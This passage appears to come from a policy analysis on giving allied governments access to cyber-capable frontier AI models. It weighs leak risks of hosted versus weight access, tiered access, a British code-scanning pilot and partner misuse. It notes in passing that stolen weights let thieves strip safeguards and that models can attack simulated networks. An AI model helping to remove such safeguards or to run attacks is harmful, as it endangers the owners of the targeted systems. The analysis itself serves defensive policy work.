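On these assumptions, 200 hosted users expose the model less than 50 holders of its weights do, although a leak is nearly three times as likely. The comparison reverses if a stolen login goes unnoticed for more than about three weeks, so the supplier's monitoring of accounts matters more than their number. The table also understates the risk of sharing weights, because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards, run many copies and give them away. Hosted access carries risk too, because in two weeks GPT-6.2 Astra could work through a network like Zero Energy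 about twenty times, and closing the login would not recover stolen data.

Once open-weight models match the restricted one, a leak of either kind adds little risk. By then the supplier will usually have a better model, which carries the same risk until open-weight models match it too. But an American developer could make a concession with little security risk by giving allied governments the weights of an older model that open-weight rivals had already matched. Those governments would then have a fallback that is not Chinese. The developer might still refuse, to protect its trade secrets.

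### Differential access for countries

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a middle course called differential access. Developers could promote lower-risk capabilities widely, give different users different degrees of access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even in the strictest case, some vetted defenders would get the capability early so that they could prepare before adversaries have it. Developers would choose an approach by weighing how dangerous the capability is and how mature and important the defender is.

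Anthropic's current arrangements look much like this, with output-only products for many customers and three tiers for direct use.

IAPS proposed the idea for organisations, but a supplier could apply it to countries. In almost every country, it could promote scans that return findings and patches, since a Costa Rican ministry that receives a patch for its tax software threatens nobody. It could manage direct use for incident response by vetting each organisation and asking its government only to help investigate leaks. By default, it would refuse to write attacks on power grids, with exceptions for a few teams in any country that has a grid to defend and a record of guarding secrets. Nationality would then have very little effect on access, except to this last capability.

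Requiring security maturity is a problem because the hospitals and small states that most need help are the least likely to pass a security review. A regional centre could use the model on their behalf, or they could buy protection from a company that has access. An article in Just Security predicts that many poorly funded organisations will move to services that a few trusted companies run and protect. That would make them safer but more dependent on firms that are mostly American.

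### What a state needs before access helps

In 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a British body that the NCSC runs with the science ministry, tried frontier models on real government software. Teams from nine organisations met weekly for a month to scan public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in usage fees, or about £32 each, according to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The participants' time, which that figure leaves out, probably cost more. One flaw let an outsider who posted a specially written comment run code on a machine that helped build an important government service. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

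The pilot's results depended heavily on staff. The models produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. One team ran each project through six stages in which AI agents challenged each other's conclusions, and a person still checked every line. The centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. It found that with good task design, many near-frontier models scan code about as well as the best. A trained team with last year's model may therefore find more flaws in code than an untrained team with Mythos. This probably does not apply to long attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successor succeeded every time.

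Even experts benefit from checking their own systems with frontier models. AISI spent two weeks doing this on a test copy of its research platform and found a mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Few national teams have people as experienced, and some have only a handful of staff. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security gives Claude credits, which help with computing bills but do not pay for staff.

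A state also needs logs of who connected to what, and staff to read them. These let defenders catch an intruder even if they never found the way in. If attacking models are still as easy to detect as the NCSC found in March, a utility with good logs and overnight staff may be safer than one that has Mythos but lacks both. AISI's December test could not show whether newer models are harder to detect, because nobody was trying to detect them.

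Defenders with access to an AI model may still lack the legal authority to scan the systems they want to protect. The British pilot hardly faced this problem because its teams scanned only code that the government had already published, which they could send to an American company with little extra review. The centre now plans to include closed code. A national cyber agency that wants to scan a private water company's controllers may need the company's consent, the manufacturer's permission and a law that lets it send the results abroad.

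Finally, somebody has to install the patches. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to patch within hours. A ministry that takes three weeks to approve an update cannot patch within hours, whichever model it uses. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Finding new flaws does not help an operator whose old equipment has a known flaw and no patch. That operator needs money to replace the equipment, or at least to disconnect it.

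A state shouldn't have to wait for access until it is fully ready. Output-only access requires much less preparation than direct use, and teams learn to sort findings through practice. But a government with a small budget should probably pay for engineers and logs before the best model.

### A partner that uses the model to attack

An allied government might use a defensive model to spy or sabotage. In several countries the cyber defenders belong to the signals-intelligence agency, so the organisation that applies for access may also be the one that hacks. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the Australian Signals Directorate does both jobs. A rule against sharing with states that have government hackers would exclude almost every state, including the United States.

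Hosted access is less useful to a partner planning attacks than it seems. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that states at the centre of a network can watch its traffic as well as cut others off. A spy agency that planned an operation with Mythos would reveal its targets to an American company, so it would have good reason to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead, even a weaker one.

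The harder case is a partner that looks for flaws in common software and keeps them secret. Scanning a router's code to fix it looks the same as scanning it to attack it, so the supplier could not tell the motive from logs alone. It could instead require partners, as a condition of access, to report any serious flaw to the software's maintainer within a fixed period. Because the supplier has a record of what the model found, it could check whether the reports arrived. A partner could still delay until near the deadline, but it could not build up a permanent stock of flaws. The United States would find it awkward to demand this while the NSA uses the same model without making a similar public promise.

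Some governments might use the model against their own journalists and opposition parties, as some customers of Gamma Group and Hacking Team did with spyware. Access should therefore depend more on the user than on the country. A hospital network in such a state needs protection as much as any other, but the interior ministry should receive only patches, not a model it can direct.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

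Most of the argument depends on numbers that companies already have or could collect, such as the rate of leaks per organisation per year and how long each leak lasted. A low leak rate would take time to establish. If 200 organisations went a year without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% each, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 vetted users, a year without leaks would put the rate below about 0.1%, so OpenAI's larger programme could show whether leaks are rare sooner than Anthropic's.

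Suppliers could measure how much access helps defenders by using the waiting lists they already have for their stricter tiers. A supplier could draw lots to decide which equally qualified organisations go first, then compare the two groups after six months on how many severe flaws remain open and how many break-ins each has suffered. If the group with access did much better, every excluded government would have a stronger case for getting it. A small difference would suggest that staffing and patching hold defenders back, and that allies should ask for help with those.

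AISI could test how far a defender's AI can lag behind an attacker's before the defence fails. It said in May that it was adding active defences to its simulated networks. It could have the same security team defend a network against GPT-6.2 Astra twice, once with a frontier model and once with the best open-weight one. If the team did nearly as well with the open-weight model, losing access to American models would be an inconvenience for an ally. If the open-weight defence failed every time, the June order would look much more serious in hindsight.

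Investigators could also record which models attackers used. If nearly all attackers used public or open-weight models, keeping restricted ones from allied defenders would be preventing very little. These counts could understate the use of downloaded models, because developers can see misuse on their own servers, while an attack with a downloaded model is counted only if the victim's investigators recognise it.
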